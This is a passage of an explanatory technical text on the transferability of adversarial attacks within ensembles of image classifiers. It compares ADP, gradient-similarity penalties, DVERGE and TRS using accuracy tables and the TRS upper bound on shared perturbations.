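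With three networks and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another. Transfer rates were much higher for two earlier methods. They were 60% to 70% for an ensemble trained with ADP, which encourages networks to spread probability differently over the wrong classes. With Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty on similar gradients, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the three networks.

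The next table shows the accuracy of whole ensembles at the same budget. For the transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues used separate, ordinarily trained ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the target ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

| Training of the three networks | Ordinary images | Transferred attacks | Direct attack on the ensemble |
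|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 88.3% | 39.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |

DVERGE lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly and stops many transferred attacks, but an attacker who knows all three networks can still fool the ensemble on almost every image. This resembles the three-number example, where neither model's attack fooled the other but a combined perturbation fooled both. The comparison is only approximate, because the ensemble averages its networks' probabilities and can be wrong even when one of them is right.

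Networks in an ensemble can differ from one another and still resemble networks outside it. Attacks computed on ordinary ensembles reduced DVERGE's accuracy from 91.3% to 51.0%. Attacks computed on a separate ensemble that the attacker trained with DVERGE reduced it to 23.8%. Using eight networks instead of three raised accuracy under the two attacks to 65.0% and 32.0%, respectively.

Keeping many networks different from one another is also difficult. Yang and colleagues trained one ensemble of five networks on more strongly altered images, expecting the networks to differ more. Most pairs became less alike, but 79% of attacks on the second network fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second.

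### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) offers a reason why the penalty on similar gradients works poorly. It proves an upper limit on how often an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class can fool two models at once:

$$\frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\dfrac{1 + s}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest value of either model's loss for the chosen wrong class on any ordinary input. $B$ is the greatest length of the models' loss gradients, $\beta$ limits how fast those gradients change, and $s$ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients. The formula applies only when the budget $\varepsilon$ is small enough that the denominator is positive.

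The square root equals $\cos(\theta/2)$ for gradients at an angle $\theta$, which is the largest cosine that a single direction can have with both gradients. The same quantity limits the shared perturbations of two linear classifiers. Making parallel gradients perpendicular therefore reduces the bracket only from 2 to 1.71. If both average losses are 0.05, $\ell_{\min}$ is 3, $\varepsilon B$ is 1 and $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 0.1, this change lowers the limit from 11.1% to 8.4%. Halving the gradients' lengths while keeping them parallel would instead lower it to 5.3%.

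The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation, so the formula limits shared perturbations as well as transferred ones. This is compatible with the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which guarantees shared perturbations only at larger sizes.

Two models' gradients may be perpendicular at the training images but not a short distance away. If the gradients change quickly, the models' decision boundaries can run close together while zigzagging in different directions, and an attacker who takes several small steps can cross both. TRS training therefore adds a second penalty, on the largest gradient anywhere near each training image.

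The experiments support adding the second penalty. With the similarity penalty alone, an ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a one-step attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.02, but 0.0% against a 50-step attack with half that budget. An attack with a smaller budget should not do more damage, so the penalty had probably masked the gradient at the starting image while leaving the decision boundaries close to it. This makes gradient masking a more likely explanation for part of the drop in orthogonal perturbations that Kariyappa and Qureshi reported.

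With both penalties, the ensemble kept 50.5% accuracy against the 50-step attack at a budget of 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02. DVERGE kept 37.1% and 10.5%, close to the 37.4% and 10.2% that Yang and colleagues had measured, so DVERGE's results seem reproducible. Against attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles at a larger budget of 0.06, TRS kept over 25% and every other method less than 6%. *TRS* reports a negligible loss of accuracy on ordinary images. However, an elastic-net attack, which doesn't work within an $L_\infty$ budget, reduced the ensemble's accuracy on MNIST to 1.4%.

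The hypothesis concerns fragile models, so low transfer within these ensembles counts against it only if the individual networks are still easy to fool. The TRS penalty on long gradients makes each network harder to fool, which could partly explain the low transfer. DVERGE has the same complication to a lesser degree, because training on images altered to mislead other networks resembles adversarial training. But a direct attack at a budget of 0.03 still defeats a DVERGE ensemble almost completely, which would be unlikely if its networks had become robust. DVERGE is therefore the stronger counterexample on natural images. However, it required deliberate training, and ordinary training on the same photographs gave networks that attackers could fool together.
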